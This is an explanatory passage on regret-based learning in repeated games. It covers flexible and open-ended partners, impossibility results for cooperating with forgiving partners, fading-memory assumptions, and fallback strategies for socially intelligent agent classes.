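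The strategic experts algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo is designed for such partners. Most of the time it follows the candidate with the best average so far, but it occasionally tries another at random. It keeps to each choice for longer as the game goes on. Early trials may mislead it, as the short trials against tit-for-tat would, but later ones are long enough to show how well a candidate does. Loftin and Oliehoek note that against a flexible partner the AI's long-run average is guaranteed to match that of the best candidate. The candidates can be strategies that react to the partner, not just fixed moves. However, the AI can do no better than its list of candidates allows, so the guarantee is weak if the designer leaves out the right one.

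### Why fictitious play is not flexible

Fictitious play is a simple learning rule from 1951 in which an agent plays the best response to the frequencies of its partner's past moves. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that fictitious play isn't flexible. They use the game from their grim-trigger example, but give both agents the AI's payoff, which is 2 if they match, 0 if they don't, and 1 if the partner plays safe.

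Suppose the AI plays left for 1,000 rounds and then tries always playing right. If the AI has played left in a fraction p of all rounds, the partner expects 2p from left, 2(1 − p) from right and 1 from safe, so it prefers left as long as p is above 1/2. The partner therefore keeps playing left until the AI has played right about 1,000 times, and the AI earns nothing in those rounds. From then on both play right and the AI earns 2 a round.

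The long-run value of "always play right" is therefore 2, but a trial of 1,000 rounds gives an average of 0. A trial of 2,000 rounds gives about 1, and it takes about 20,000 rounds to get within 0.1 of the true value.

A larger c would cover this case, but no value of c covers every case, because the AI can always play left for longer before the trial. For the bound to allow an error of 2 after a trial of 1,000 rounds, c has to be at least 2 × 1,000ʳ. If the AI had first played left a million times, the error would still be 2 after a trial of a million rounds, and c would have to be at least 2 × 1,000,000ʳ.

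A haulier's AI that had learned in this way from 1,000 days of morning deliveries would need almost three years of evening ones before it changed. The delay would come from its long record of mornings, not from any spite. The strategic experts algorithm could stop trying evening deliveries long before then.

Slightly weaker assumptions don't help much. Loftin and Oliehoek mention Poland and Hutter's algorithm, which lets the necessary trial length grow during the game, but only more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. After 10,000 rounds the fourth root is 10, whereas a trial against fictitious play may need to last 10,000 rounds. A version of fictitious play that counted only the last 100 moves would be flexible, since it would change after about 50. The full version is what Loftin and Oliehoek call open-ended because it eventually forgives, but there is no fixed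 time by which it does so.

### Comparing the AI with strategies that react

Policy regret in its basic form compares the AI with alternatives that repeat one move. This is a low bar if the best way to deal with a partner is to respond to what it does. Liu and colleagues raise the bar with Repeated Policy Regret:

$$R_T\ =\ \max_{\hat\pi\in\mathcal{C}}\ J_T(\hat\pi,\phi)\ -\ J_T(\pi,\phi)$$

Here π lists the AI's strategy in each round, φ lists the partner's, and J_T is the AI's expected total payoff over T rounds. The alternative π̂ can be any list of strategies in the permitted set 𝒞. When the AI switches to π̂, φ stays the same, but the partner's moves may change because the history has changed.

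In the earlier example, an AI that cooperates with tit-for-tat for all 100 rounds earns 200. The best alternative earns 201 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. The AI's Repeated Policy Regret is therefore 1, while its external regret is 100.

The permitted set can't include every alternative. Suppose the partner lays a coin heads or tails each round and the AI scores 1 for a correct guess. Whatever the AI's strategy, the partner can choose a sequence of 100 sides in which each is the side the AI is less likely to guess. The AI then scores at most 50 on average, while an alternative that may change its strategy every round can guess the exact sequence and score 100. The regret is at least half a point a round, so Liu and colleagues require the total change in the alternative's strategy to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

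That requirement isn't enough, because an alternative with a perfect memory can still score 100 by following a single unchanging rule that specifies what to guess after one round, after two rounds, and so on. The alternative's memory therefore has to be imperfect, and the paper proves that the partner's memory must be imperfect too.

### How one round of memory can hold the whole past

One might think that a partner with a memory of one round would be easy to learn about. The proof in Liu and colleagues shows that it need not be. They use a prisoner's dilemma in which the AI earns 3 if both cooperate, 4 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. The partner has two extra moves, M₁ and M₂, which earn the AI nothing, and it opens with one of them. It then follows a rule that uses only the last round:

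- If its own last move was M₁, it copies the AI's last move.
- If its own last move was M₂, it does the opposite of the AI's last move.
- If its own last move was C or D, it repeats that move.

The AI chooses its first move without knowing whether the partner will open with M₁ or M₂. If the AI cooperates first with probability 1/2 or more, the partner that opens with M₂ will defect forever with probability at least 1/2. If the AI is more likely to defect first, the partner that opens with M₁ will defect forever with probability more than 1/2. So against one of the two partners, the AI can average at most 2.5 a round, by earning 4 a round with probability 1/2 and 1 a round otherwise. An alternative that always makes the right opening move would earn at least 3 a round.

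The partner behaves like a grim trigger although it never looks back more than one round, because its own last move records how the AI opened. If the AI opened badly in round 1, the partner plays D and then repeats it every round, so it is still playing D in round 999.

Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, reject sliding windows of memory for the same reason and assume instead that the partner forgets everything at regular intervals. Their example is a hospital that audits how temporary staff use patient records, where a new employee replaces each one after a certain number of audits. This assumption does ensure that no memory carries over, but it suits a series of short-lived partners better than one long relationship.

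### Memory that fades

Liu and colleagues deal with the notebook by making the past harder to read. Take two histories that agree in their last L rounds but differ in any way before that. For each move, the partner's probability after one history may exceed its probability after the other by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{L+1}}$$

where γ is a constant below 1. A smaller γ means that the partner forgets faster. The partner's memory can still go back to the first round, but each further round of shared recent history makes older events matter less.

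An AI can then ignore old rounds with little error. In a two-player game, the error from ignoring everything more than m rounds back shrinks in proportion to (5γ)^(m+1). The proof requires γ to be at most 1/(2(N + 2)), where N is the number of agents, so at most 1/8 for two. At γ = 1/8, looking back nine rounds brings (5γ)^(m+1) below 0.01.

Finding a good strategy is still hard because the AI's strategies in successive rounds interact. Making small improvements to the current strategy can lead to one that is only locally best. One of the paper's algorithms relies on a solver that can find the globally best strategy. If the total change in the alternative's strategy stays bounded, the regret then grows in proportion to T^0.8, apart from errors from the solver and from ignoring old rounds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a solver may be computationally infeasible.

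Theorem 4.1 avoids the solver by using a weaker measure, Local Repeated Policy Regret, which is based on changing the AI's strategy in only one round at a time. Ordinary gradient steps can keep this regret low. But for two agents with two moves each, the bound contains the factor 4^(m+1)/√T. With m = 9 and an alternative whose total change is 1, T must exceed 10¹⁶ to bring that term down to 0.01, even ignoring the factors the theorem omits.

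### What fading memory excludes

The condition covers every L, including L = 0, where the two histories need not agree even on the last round. With the limit of 1/8, the factor is then 1/(1 − 1/8) = 8/7, so no move may be more than 8/7 times as likely after one history as after any other.

If the partner has two moves, this is tighter than it sounds, because the factor applies to the probability of each move. Let p and q be the partner's highest and lowest probabilities of cooperating after any history. Then p/q and (1 − q)/(1 − p) must both be at most 8/7, so the gap between p and q is widest when p = 8/15 and q = 7/15.

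| Recent rounds that agree (L) | Largest factor | Widest range for the probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/7 | 46.7% to 53.3% |
| 1 | 64/63 | 49.6% to 50.4% |
| 2 | 512/511 | 49.95% to 50.05% |

Tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 after cooperation and 0 after defection, so it is excluded for every γ below 1, including 1/8. Adding random errors would bring it within the limit of 8/7 only if it made the wrong move in at least 7/15 (about 47%) of rounds.

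In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, an AI gains 1 immediately by defecting. A partner in this class can respond by lowering its probability of cooperating by at most 1/15, which lowers the AI's payoff by at most 2/15 in the next round and by less than 0.04 in all later rounds together. Always defecting is therefore the best response to every partner in the class. An AI that kept its external regret low would end up doing the same, so under the 1/8 limit the new measure makes no practical difference in this game.

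### Letting reciprocating partners back in

Noisy tit-for-tat can meet the condition of the paper's remaining algorithm. The partner must remember only a fixed number of rounds, M, and make every move with at least some minimum probability after every history. Powers and Shoham had suggested much the same restriction for partners with short memories. The partner's strategy must also change slowly over the game.

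The minimum probability works because errors corrupt the information a partner stores in its own moves. Suppose a partner tries to preserve a message by repeating its last move but makes the wrong move 10% of the time. After ten rounds, its move matches the original only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

Tit-for-tat with 10% errors is in this class with M = 1, and cooperating is still the best response to it. Defecting gains the AI 1 immediately but makes the partner 80 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the next round, which lowers the AI's expected payoff in that round by 1.6. The guarantee applies to full Repeated Policy Regret and requires no special solver. The AI and the alternatives it is compared with must also obey the minimum probability, so they will sometimes defect by design.

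The number of rounds grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds, other things being equal. The constants are a much bigger problem. With two agents, two moves each, M = 1 and a minimum probability of 10%, one factor in the detailed bound exceeds 10³¹. The bound proves that learning eventually works, but it gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

The experiments in the paper are more encouraging, though they concern the local measure. Liu and colleagues used the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone:

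| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| AI hunts stag | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| AI hunts hare | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are equilibria of the stage game. In a single round, stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 2/3, so agents that start out unsure of each other can easily settle for hares. Liu and colleagues tested memories of one, two and three rounds, with 10,000 runs of 100,000 steps each from random starting strategies. They report that minimizing Local Repeated Policy Regret led the agents to the stag equilibrium more often, and they plot the average payoffs without listing the values. Both hunters ran the same algorithm, so this is a self-play result and weak evidence about partners that someone else built.

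## Why can no AI learn to cooperate with every forgiving partner?

Fictitious play eventually forgives any run of mismatched moves, but it can take arbitrarily long, so guarantees for flexible partners don't cover it. Assuming only that a partner forgives eventually, with no time limit, is too weak to give a guarantee. Loftin and Oliehoek proved in 2022 that for any learning algorithm, there is a partner that always forgives eventually and still keeps the AI below the payoff it could have had.

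### Open-ended partners

As with flexible partners, the designer first lists some candidate strategies for the AI. A partner φ is *open-ended* if each candidate e has a value μₑ such that

$$V(e,\phi\mid h)\ =\ \mu_e\quad\text{for every history } h$$

Here V is the long-run average payoff the AI can expect if it follows e forever after the history h. If the average never settles, V is the lowest level it keeps returning to. So an AI that permanently commits to a candidate will still earn that candidate's full long-run payoff, whatever happened before.

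A grim trigger fails this test because its first punishment permanently lowers what some candidate can earn. Every flexible partner passes. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that fictitious play passes in any game where both agents receive the same payoff and the candidates are fixed moves. The haulier's AI that counts missed slots also passes, even without its 30-day limit on penalties. A retailer with 1,000 earlier misses may wait 1,000 days for normal terms after its next miss, but if it never misses another slot, those days don't affect its long-run average.

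The AI therefore can't ruin its prospects with such a partner. But it may not find out which candidate to commit to, because any trial might be too short. In slides about the paper, Loftin and Oliehoek illustrate this with the game from their grim-trigger example, in which the AI always earns 1 when the partner plays safe. The partner predicts that the AI will play left for n rounds and then switch to right. It plays safe for n + 1 rounds, and then plays left only if the AI has not switched. An AI that tries left for 100 rounds earns 1 each round and never learns that left is worth 2. Extending the trial to 1,000 rounds doesn't help if the partner plays safe for 1,001.

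### The theorem

The proof uses the repeated coordination game with N labels, where each match earns the AI 1. The candidates are the N strategies that always name one label. Regret is the long-run average that the best candidate would have earned against the partner, minus the AI's own long-run average. For every N of at least 3, every learning algorithm and every δ > 0, there is an open-ended partner that causes

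$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ \frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2$$

δ can be as small as we like. We choose the partner after fixing the algorithm, so different algorithms may fail against different partners.

To find a forgiving partner that a given algorithm can't learn to cooperate with, Loftin and Oliehoek ask what the algorithm would do against a partner that names labels at random. The algorithm might eventually settle on one label, keep switching forever, or do either with some probability.

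### A learner that settles

Suppose there are ten labels, and the AI experiments for 1,000 rounds and then keeps whichever label matched most often. Its partner names labels at random during those 1,000 rounds. After that, the partner rewards one label, say 7, by naming it whenever the AI named it in the previous round. Otherwise the partner keeps naming labels at random. Always naming 7 yields an average payoff of 1 per round in the long run, and always naming any other label yields 1/10.

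The AI has seen only noise when it makes its final choice, so the choice can't depend on which label the partner will reward. As in the one-round game, the AI must give at least one of the ten labels a probability of 1/10 or less. The partner rewards that label, so with a probability of at least 9/10, the AI settles on a different one and averages 1/10 forever, although naming 7 twice in a row would have produced a match.

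This works even if the AI doesn't settle at a fixed time. If it is certain to settle eventually, there is a round τ by which it has settled with probability at least 1 − δ, and the partner plays randomly until then. The AI's expected average payoff is at most 2/N + δ. The first 1/N is the chance that it settled on the rewarded label, the second is the rate at which it matches the partner by chance if it settled on any other label, and δ bounds the chance that it settles after τ. The best candidate earns 1, so regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ.

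This late-rewarding partner is also flexible, because it never delays a reward beyond round τ. A learner that settles can therefore fail even within the narrower class of flexible partners. The strategic experts algorithm avoids this failure by continuing to explore, but that leaves it vulnerable to a different partner.

### A learner that never stops exploring

The next partner holds out longer than the AI does. Each time the AI switches to a new label, this partner names labels at random for a certain number of rounds. If the AI is still naming the same label after that, the partner names it too, until the AI switches again. The AI could therefore get a perfect long-run score of 1 a round by committing to any label.

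If the AI tests labels for 100 rounds, then 200, then 400, the partner plays randomly for exactly as many rounds each time, so the AI leaves each label just as the partner would have joined it.

Random trial lengths don't solve the problem. Suppose the AI ends each trial with a 1% chance per round, so a trial lasts 100 rounds on average. The partner can hold out for 299 rounds in the first trial, leaving the AI less than a 5% chance of outlasting it. Holding out for 368 rounds in the second trial lowers that chance to below 2.5%, and adding about 69 rounds in each later trial halves it again. These chances add up to less than 10% over the whole infinite game, so the AI has a more than 90% chance of seeing only random labels.

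The same halving works for any learner that is certain to keep switching. The chance that the AI ever outlasts the partner can be kept below any δ > 0, so the AI averages at most 1/N + δ and its regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that this construction defeats both the strategic experts algorithm and Poland and Hutter's algorithm, which tolerates slowly growing trial lengths. The guarantees for these algorithms still hold, because they don't cover a partner whose demands grow this freely.

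### A learner that might do either

An AI could toss a coin at the start and then either settle or explore forever. Let γ be the probability that it never settles when its partner names labels at random. The late-rewarding partner then causes regret of at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ, and the outlasting partner causes regret of at least γ((N − 1)/N − δ).

Raising γ protects the AI against the late-rewarding partner but exposes it to the outlasting one. Since the partner comes second, the AI faces whichever hurts it more. The designer's best choice is a γ that makes the two limits roughly equal, and working out the regret at that point gives the formula in the theorem. The table shows the lower limits on regret, leaving out δ:

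| Labels (N) | AI settles | AI never stops exploring | Any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

With ten labels, then, some forgiving partner holds the AI to an average of 0.68 or less when 1 was available.

The last column understates the problem in small games. An AI that settles earns 1 with probability at most 1/N and earns 1/N otherwise, so its regret is at least ((N − 1)/N)², which is more than (N − 2)/N. With q = (N − 1)/N, balancing the two partners again shows that no AI can guarantee regret below q²/(1 + q). This bound is 0.27 for three labels and 0.43 for ten. For two labels it is 0.17, where the theorem's formula would give zero. Both formulas approach 1/2 for very large N.

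### How much does the partner need to know?

The outlasting partner needs detailed knowledge of the AI's algorithm, which a haulier's AI would rarely have. It also harms itself by keeping the AI guessing. If both agents earn 1 for a match, it gives up nine-tenths of the available payoff in the ten-label game. The theorem is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often an AI would meet such a partner.

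But a partner can outlast the AI without studying it. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, give an example that only requires counting the agent's actions. One action always earns 1. Another earns 0 until the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has ever taken the first action, and then earns 2. The agent must also have taken the first action a minimum number of times, which varies across a family of such environments. An agent that makes a mistake can always recover, and the reward it loses by doing so is at most the number of rounds already played. Yet no single deterministic policy does as well as possible both in all these environments and in one where the second action never earns anything.

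Their example isn't quite open-ended, since an agent that takes only the second action from the start earns nothing. A small change fixes this. Suppose the retailer's AI can place a routine order, which earns 1, or propose a joint delivery, which earns 2 if the haulier's AI accepts and 0 if it refuses. Consider two partners:

- The refuser never accepts.
- The demanding partner accepts once the current run of proposals is longer than the number of rounds before the run began, and also longer than some number M.

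Both partners are open-ended. Routine orders always earn 1 a round, and constant proposals eventually earn 2 a round from the demanding partner, whatever happened earlier.

Take any AI that doesn't randomize, and suppose that from round M onwards against the refuser, proposals always make up less than half of the AI's moves so far. Against the demanding partner with this M, the AI can never make a long enough run of proposals, because such a run would bring proposals to more than half of all its moves. The demanding partner therefore refuses every time, so the AI can't tell it from the refuser and averages at most 1 when it could have averaged 2.

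If the AI instead keeps returning to a share of half or more, its average against the refuser repeatedly falls to 1/2 or less, whereas routine orders would have earned 1. So at least one of the two partners causes regret of 1/2 or more, which is 1/4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The demanding partner only needs to know the number M about the AI. An AI that randomizes can escape this partner, for example by attempting ever-longer runs of proposals with a probability that shrinks slowly enough that one eventually happens. Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem also covers such AIs.

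### Can a computer run the bad partner?

If the AI is a program, the bad partner can be one too, which makes the theorem matter more in practice. The late-rewarding partner is a very short program, since it has to store only τ and one label. The outlasting partner is also a program if the AI is one and is certain to keep switching. It can calculate the AI's chance of staying with its current label for 100 more rounds, then 101, and so on, until it finds a number of rounds for which the chance is small enough.

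This search can go on forever if the AI might settle on one label. Even after a million rounds on the same label, no general method can tell whether the AI has stopped switching for good or will switch again. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore left open whether, for learners that might do either, the theorem holds with a partner that a computer can run.

By the sharper count, a mixed learner's regret against the late-rewarding partner is at least about (1 − γ)((N − 1)/N)². This is above zero unless γ = 1, in which case the outlasting partner's search always ends. So no AI that runs on a computer can do as well as the best candidate against every open-ended partner that runs on a computer.

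The size of the unavoidable loss is less clear. With ten labels and γ = 0.99, the late-rewarding partner only guarantees a regret of at least 0.008. The demanding partner guarantees much more, but only against AIs that don't randomize. The uncertainty is therefore about AIs that randomize and almost always keep exploring.

Other impossibility results don't close it, because they concern different classes of partner. The partner that Liu and colleagues used in 2026 to rule out perfect memory is easy to program, but it never forgives a wrong opening. *On the Impossibility of Achieving No Regrets in Repeated Games* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that no strategy can guarantee zero regret once even one player is slightly responsive. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that learning from a reasonable number of rounds is impossible if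 the partner has unlimited memory or changes how it responds over time.

### How fast must a partner forgive?

Between a fixed time limit and none at all, a designer can let the time to forgive grow with the length of the game, as long as it grows more slowly. Ryabko and Hutter prove a positive result of this kind. They require that after any k rounds, an agent that knows its environment can get back to the best possible level of reward, losing only an amount that becomes negligible compared with k. For any countable family of such environments, there is one policy whose long-run average is the best possible in every member. (A countable family is one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.)

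The rate matters because an AI has to keep testing whether a different strategy would pay more, and each test may set it back.

| Rounds played (k) | Setback if it grows with √k | Setback if it grows with k |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |

In the middle column, the setback falls from 1% of the game so far to 0.1%, so the AI can keep testing while barely lowering its average. In the last column, the setback from a single late test can be as large as the whole game so far. The demanding partner and fictitious play are both in this column.

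Ryabko and Hutter's policy treats one environment as its working hypothesis and plays the best strategy for it. From time to time it picks another environment that would give a higher reward if it were the true one, and acts as if it were. It continues until it either gets close to that reward or can rule the environment out.

The partners that computers can run form a countable family, so the result covers every such partner that forgives fast enough. It is far broader than a guarantee for flexible partners with fixed candidates. But it comes with no time allowance T₀, because the policy works through its candidates one by one and the true partner could be anywhere on the list.

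If recovery is possible but may be arbitrarily slow, Ryabko and Hutter can guarantee only that the AI's average comes close to the best value again and again. It may drop well below that value in between. For a retailer, this could mean decades of good deliveries followed by even longer periods of bad ones.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora restore a guarantee by assuming that the partner has limited memory, never changes its way of responding, and responds similarly to similar strategies. They call this last property "consistent", a use of the word that is unrelated to external regret. Against such partners, their algorithms keep policy regret to about √T over T rounds. Without consistency, learning stays hard when the AI has a very large number of strategies.

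### Excusing early mistakes

A designer might prefer to leave the partner class alone and use a more lenient measure of regret. Loftin and Oliehoek define one called open-ended regret:

$$R^{\text{oe}}(\pi,\phi)\ =\ \max_{e}\ \inf_{h}\ V(e,\phi\mid h)\ -\ V(\pi,\phi)$$

The benchmark is what a candidate would earn if an adversary chose the AI's moves for some finite opening period and then handed over control. If the adversary could trigger a permanent punishment, the benchmark is what the candidate would earn under that punishment.

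Against the grim trigger that insists on left, an adversary could play right once. No candidate earns more than 1 a round after that, so the benchmark is 1. An AI that opens with right and then earns 1 a round has an open-ended regret of 0, although its ordinary regret is 1. An AI that instead opens with left and earns 2 a round has an open-ended regret of −1.

This measure makes no difference with the partners in the theorem. They are open-ended, so an adversary can't lower what any candidate earns in the long run. The benchmark stays at μₑ, and the lower bound on regret is unchanged. The AI's difficulty with these partners doesn't come from an early mistake that it can't undo.

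Guarded optimality also excuses early mistakes, but the algorithms that achieve it rely on partners with short memories, because the AI then knows how much there is to explore. Ryabko and Hutter use a similar benchmark, the best average that an agent can still be sure of attaining after the worst possible opening. They prove that a single policy can reach it for every member of a countable family, but again only if temporary setbacks are short compared with the game so far.

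### Two ways to rule out such partners

In a game with shared payoffs, the partners in the proof make both agents worse off. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest replacing open-endedness with the assumption that a partner adapts only when it has a reason to. They discuss two versions of this assumption without proving a guarantee for either.

One version assumes that partners are computationally rational, meaning that they use extra complexity only when the gain in payoff justifies it. In the ten-label game, the outlasting partner has to calculate how long the AI will stay with each label, and it earns only about 0.1 a round. A partner that always names label 3 needs no memory, and any competent learner would soon match it, after which both would earn 1 a round. An agent penalized even slightly for using memory or computation would therefore not choose to be the outlasting partner.

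Whether a partner benefits from being complex depends on whom it expects to meet. Counting the other player's moves, as fictitious play does, is worth the effort for an agent that will meet others with different fixed habits, but not for one that will meet only agents that adapt to it. Stubbornness can also help when interests conflict. In Chicken, a partner that dares until the AI has yielded 1,000 times in a row may get a higher payoff than one that gives in early, so the assumption would exclude fewer troublesome partners in such games.

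The other version limits how deeply partners reason about others. A level-0 agent doesn't reason about its partner and might repeat one label. A level-1 agent plays the best response to a level-0 agent, a level-2 agent to a level-1 agent, and so on. To outlast an AI by predicting it, a partner must reason at least one level above it. If no partner goes beyond level 3, an AI at level 4 can predict all of them, and none of them can predict it.

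The designer still has to decide what level-0 agents do, and the behaviour of agents at every higher level depends on that choice. Suppose the retailer's developers assume that level-0 agents name label 3, while the haulier's developers assume label 5. An agent built on either assumption will name its own developers' label at every level, so the two AIs will fail to match in the first round, however deeply they reason. After that, each AI is facing an agent that its model did not allow for.

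## Does it help to assume that partners are rational and cooperate among themselves?

In a game with shared payoffs, a partner that holds out longer than the AI also gives up most of what it could earn, and a rational partner would not keep doing this.

In 2023, Loftin and colleagues proposed a model that excludes such partners. Every agent in it is consistent, and any two are compatible. Loftin and colleagues call these agents socially intelligent, though they don't claim to capture what psychologists mean by the term.

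### The formal definitions

Payoffs in the model lie between 0 and 1, and the game lasts a fixed number of rounds, T. Let u(x, y) be an agent's payoff when it plays x and its partner plays y, and let xₜ and yₜ be the moves they actually make in round t. The agent's external regret is

$$R^{\text{ext}}\ =\ \max_{x}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,u(x,y_t)-u(x_t,y_t)\,\big]$$

The agent is (δ, ε, T)-consistent if its average regret, R^ext/T, is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever strategy its partner follows. It must meet this requirement in every game in the model's set.

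Call an equilibrium of the stage game undominated if no other equilibrium is at least as good for both agents and better for at least one. Two agents are (δ, ε, T)-compatible if, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is an undominated equilibrium s for which

$$v_i(s)-\bar u_i\ \le\ \varepsilon\qquad\text{for both } i=1 \text{ and } i=2$$

Here vᵢ(s) is what agent i would earn per round in the equilibrium, and ūᵢ is what it actually earned on average. A class is socially intelligent if every member is consistent and every pair of members, including two copies of the same agent, is compatible.

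This definition of compatibility comes from the published follow-up by Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*. The 2023 definition is looser and allows some poor outcomes, because it rules out an equilibrium only if another is better for both agents, and it requires only one of the two agents to come close to its equilibrium payoff. Suppose two agents in Chicken both dare in half the rounds and both yield in the other half, so each averages 1. They meet the 2023 definition because one equilibrium gives one of the agents only 1, but they fail the 2025 definition because every undominated equilibrium gives at least one of them 4/3 or more.

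### How this differs from the criteria of Powers and Shoham

Powers and Shoham also combined a requirement about unfamiliar partners with one about cooperation. But their criteria describe the AI a designer is building, whereas a socially intelligent class mainly describes the partners that AI will meet.

The requirement about unfamiliar partners is also stricter here. Suppose the retailer's AI is a learner that has drifted into always asking for evening slots. If learners are outside the target class, the haulier's AI can meet Powers and Shoham's requirement by earning its security value, 2/3 a round in the original payoffs. A consistent agent has to earn close to 1, so it must accept the evening slots rather than fall back on a safe strategy.

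Powers and Shoham required cooperation only between copies of one algorithm, while the members of a socially intelligent class can be quite different. Powers and Shoham also required their guarantee to hold for every game longer than some T₀, whereas a socially intelligent agent may be designed for one particular length T.

Powers and Shoham had considered consistency against everyone and rejected it. They argued that the idea came from games with large populations, where one agent's moves hardly affect what the others do later. In a game between two agents, requiring it rules out cooperating with tit-for-tat.

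### Regret compared with fictitious play

Loftin and colleagues doubt that most real agents, including people, use algorithms that guarantee low external regret. They think it more realistic that an agent builds a model of its partner from past behavior and responds to that. They therefore define a weaker kind of consistency, which compares the agent with fictitious play:

$$R^{\text{sto}}\ =\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,u(f_t,y_t)-u(x_t,y_t)\,\big]$$

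Here fₜ is the move that fictitious play would have chosen in round t, with ties broken at random. The paper calls this quantity stochastic regret, and calls an agent stochastically consistent if its average stochastic regret is low against every partner. An agent with low external regret is adversarially consistent.

Stochastic regret and external regret can differ when a partner's behavior keeps changing. Suppose an agent earns 1 each time it names the same label as its partner, and the partner alternates between A and B for 100 rounds, starting with A. Fictitious play guesses in odd rounds, when the counts of A and B are equal, and names A in even rounds, when the partner names B. It earns about 25, while always naming A would have earned 50. An agent that also earns 25 has no stochastic regret but an external regret of 25.

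Stochastic regret is never larger than external regret. Fictitious play always picks the move with the best record so far, so whatever it earns in a round also adds to that move's total. The best total therefore grows by at least as much as fictitious play earns.

### Building a socially intelligent agent

The definitions would be useless if no agent could meet them. Loftin and colleagues show that one can, using what they call a fallback strategy:

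1. Before play begins, the designers choose an undominated equilibrium for each game as their convention.
2. The agent plays its part of the convention and keeps track of its stochastic regret.
3. If the total reaches εT − 1, the agent switches to fictitious play for all remaining rounds.

The agent is consistent because it can lose at most 1 more in the round when it crosses the threshold, and fictitious play adds no stochastic regret after that. Its total regret therefore stays within εT against any partner.

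The threshold must also be high enough that two members rarely abandon their convention by accident. This matters when the convention involves chance. In one equilibrium of Chicken, each agent dares with probability 2/3, so even an honest partner will dare five times in a row about 13% of the time. Neither agent can tell from a few moves whether the other has deviated, but large regrets are unlikely while both follow the equilibrium. Theorem 4.3 shows that the following allowance is enough:

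$$\varepsilon\ =\ 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}\ +\ \frac1T$$

With a 5% probability of failure, this bound on average regret is about 0.60 after 100 rounds and 0.06 after 10,000. Since no payoff exceeds 1, a bound of 0.60 is a very weak guarantee.

Suppose the coordination game's payoffs are scaled so that a match on A earns 1 and a match on B earns 0.5, and the convention is A. If the partner always plays B, the agent loses about 0.5 a round by sticking to the convention. In a game of 100 rounds, its regret never reaches the threshold of 59, so it plays A to the end and earns nothing. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 592, and the agent abandons the convention after 1,185 rounds, or more than three years at one delivery a day.

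A designer can do much better with a deterministic convention, because the agent can then switch to a fallback as soon as its partner deviates from it. If the fallback is fictitious play, the agent would match the B partner from the second round.

An earlier agent of this kind gives its partners more chances. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) describes agents that try every combination of moves, encode their payoffs in further moves to share them, and compute an approximate equilibrium. They then play this equilibrium in blocks, with n² rounds in block n. If an agent's moves stray too far from the equilibrium frequencies, all the agents switch to an algorithm with low external regret for a somewhat longer period, then return to the equilibrium. An honest agent will stray this far by chance only a finite number of times. However, the stages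 before equilibrium play can take time exponential in the size of the game.

### The version for external regret

To keep external regret low, the fallback has to be something other than fictitious play. Loftin and colleagues use multiplicative weights, which gives every move an equal weight at the start. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with what the move would have earned, and it chooses its next move with probabilities proportional to the weights. (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would favor the worst moves.)

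Theorem 4.4 is supposed to give the corresponding allowance, but the printed formula can't be right. It includes the term √((T/2) ln(1/δ)), which is about 12 after 100 rounds and 122 after 10,000, although an average regret can't exceed 1. The term is a bound on total regret that nobody divided by T, and the 2025 paper repeats the slip. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) likewise gives the bound for multiplicative weights, √((T/2) ln N) with N moves, as a limit on the total. With the division carried out, the allowance is

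$$\varepsilon\ =\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\ +\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}\ +\ \frac1T\ +\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T}}$$

The terms allow for bad luck while both agents follow the convention, for the cost of learning after a switch, for the round in which the agent switches, and for bad luck in the agent's own random moves. The table compares the two versions for δ = 5% and two moves:

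| Rounds (T) | Average stochastic regret allowed | Average external regret allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.045 |

The stricter definition has the smaller numbers only because its proof uses a tighter estimate. Stochastic regret never exceeds external regret, so an agent built this way meets both definitions. Under either definition, cutting the allowance to about a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

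### Consistent partners can settle for too little

Suppose first that a designer drops the compatibility assumption and assumes only that partners are consistent. Two consistent agents can play (B, B) in the coordination game forever. Neither has any regret, because B is the best reply to B, yet each earns half of what it could.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which neither agent would have earned more by always making one particular move. Monnot and Piliouras prove that, for any such equilibrium, there are agents with low external regret that converge to it. These agents repeat a fixed list of joint moves and switch to an ordinary low-regret algorithm if anyone departs from the list. This is the fallback strategy again, but the list they follow as a convention may be a poor one.

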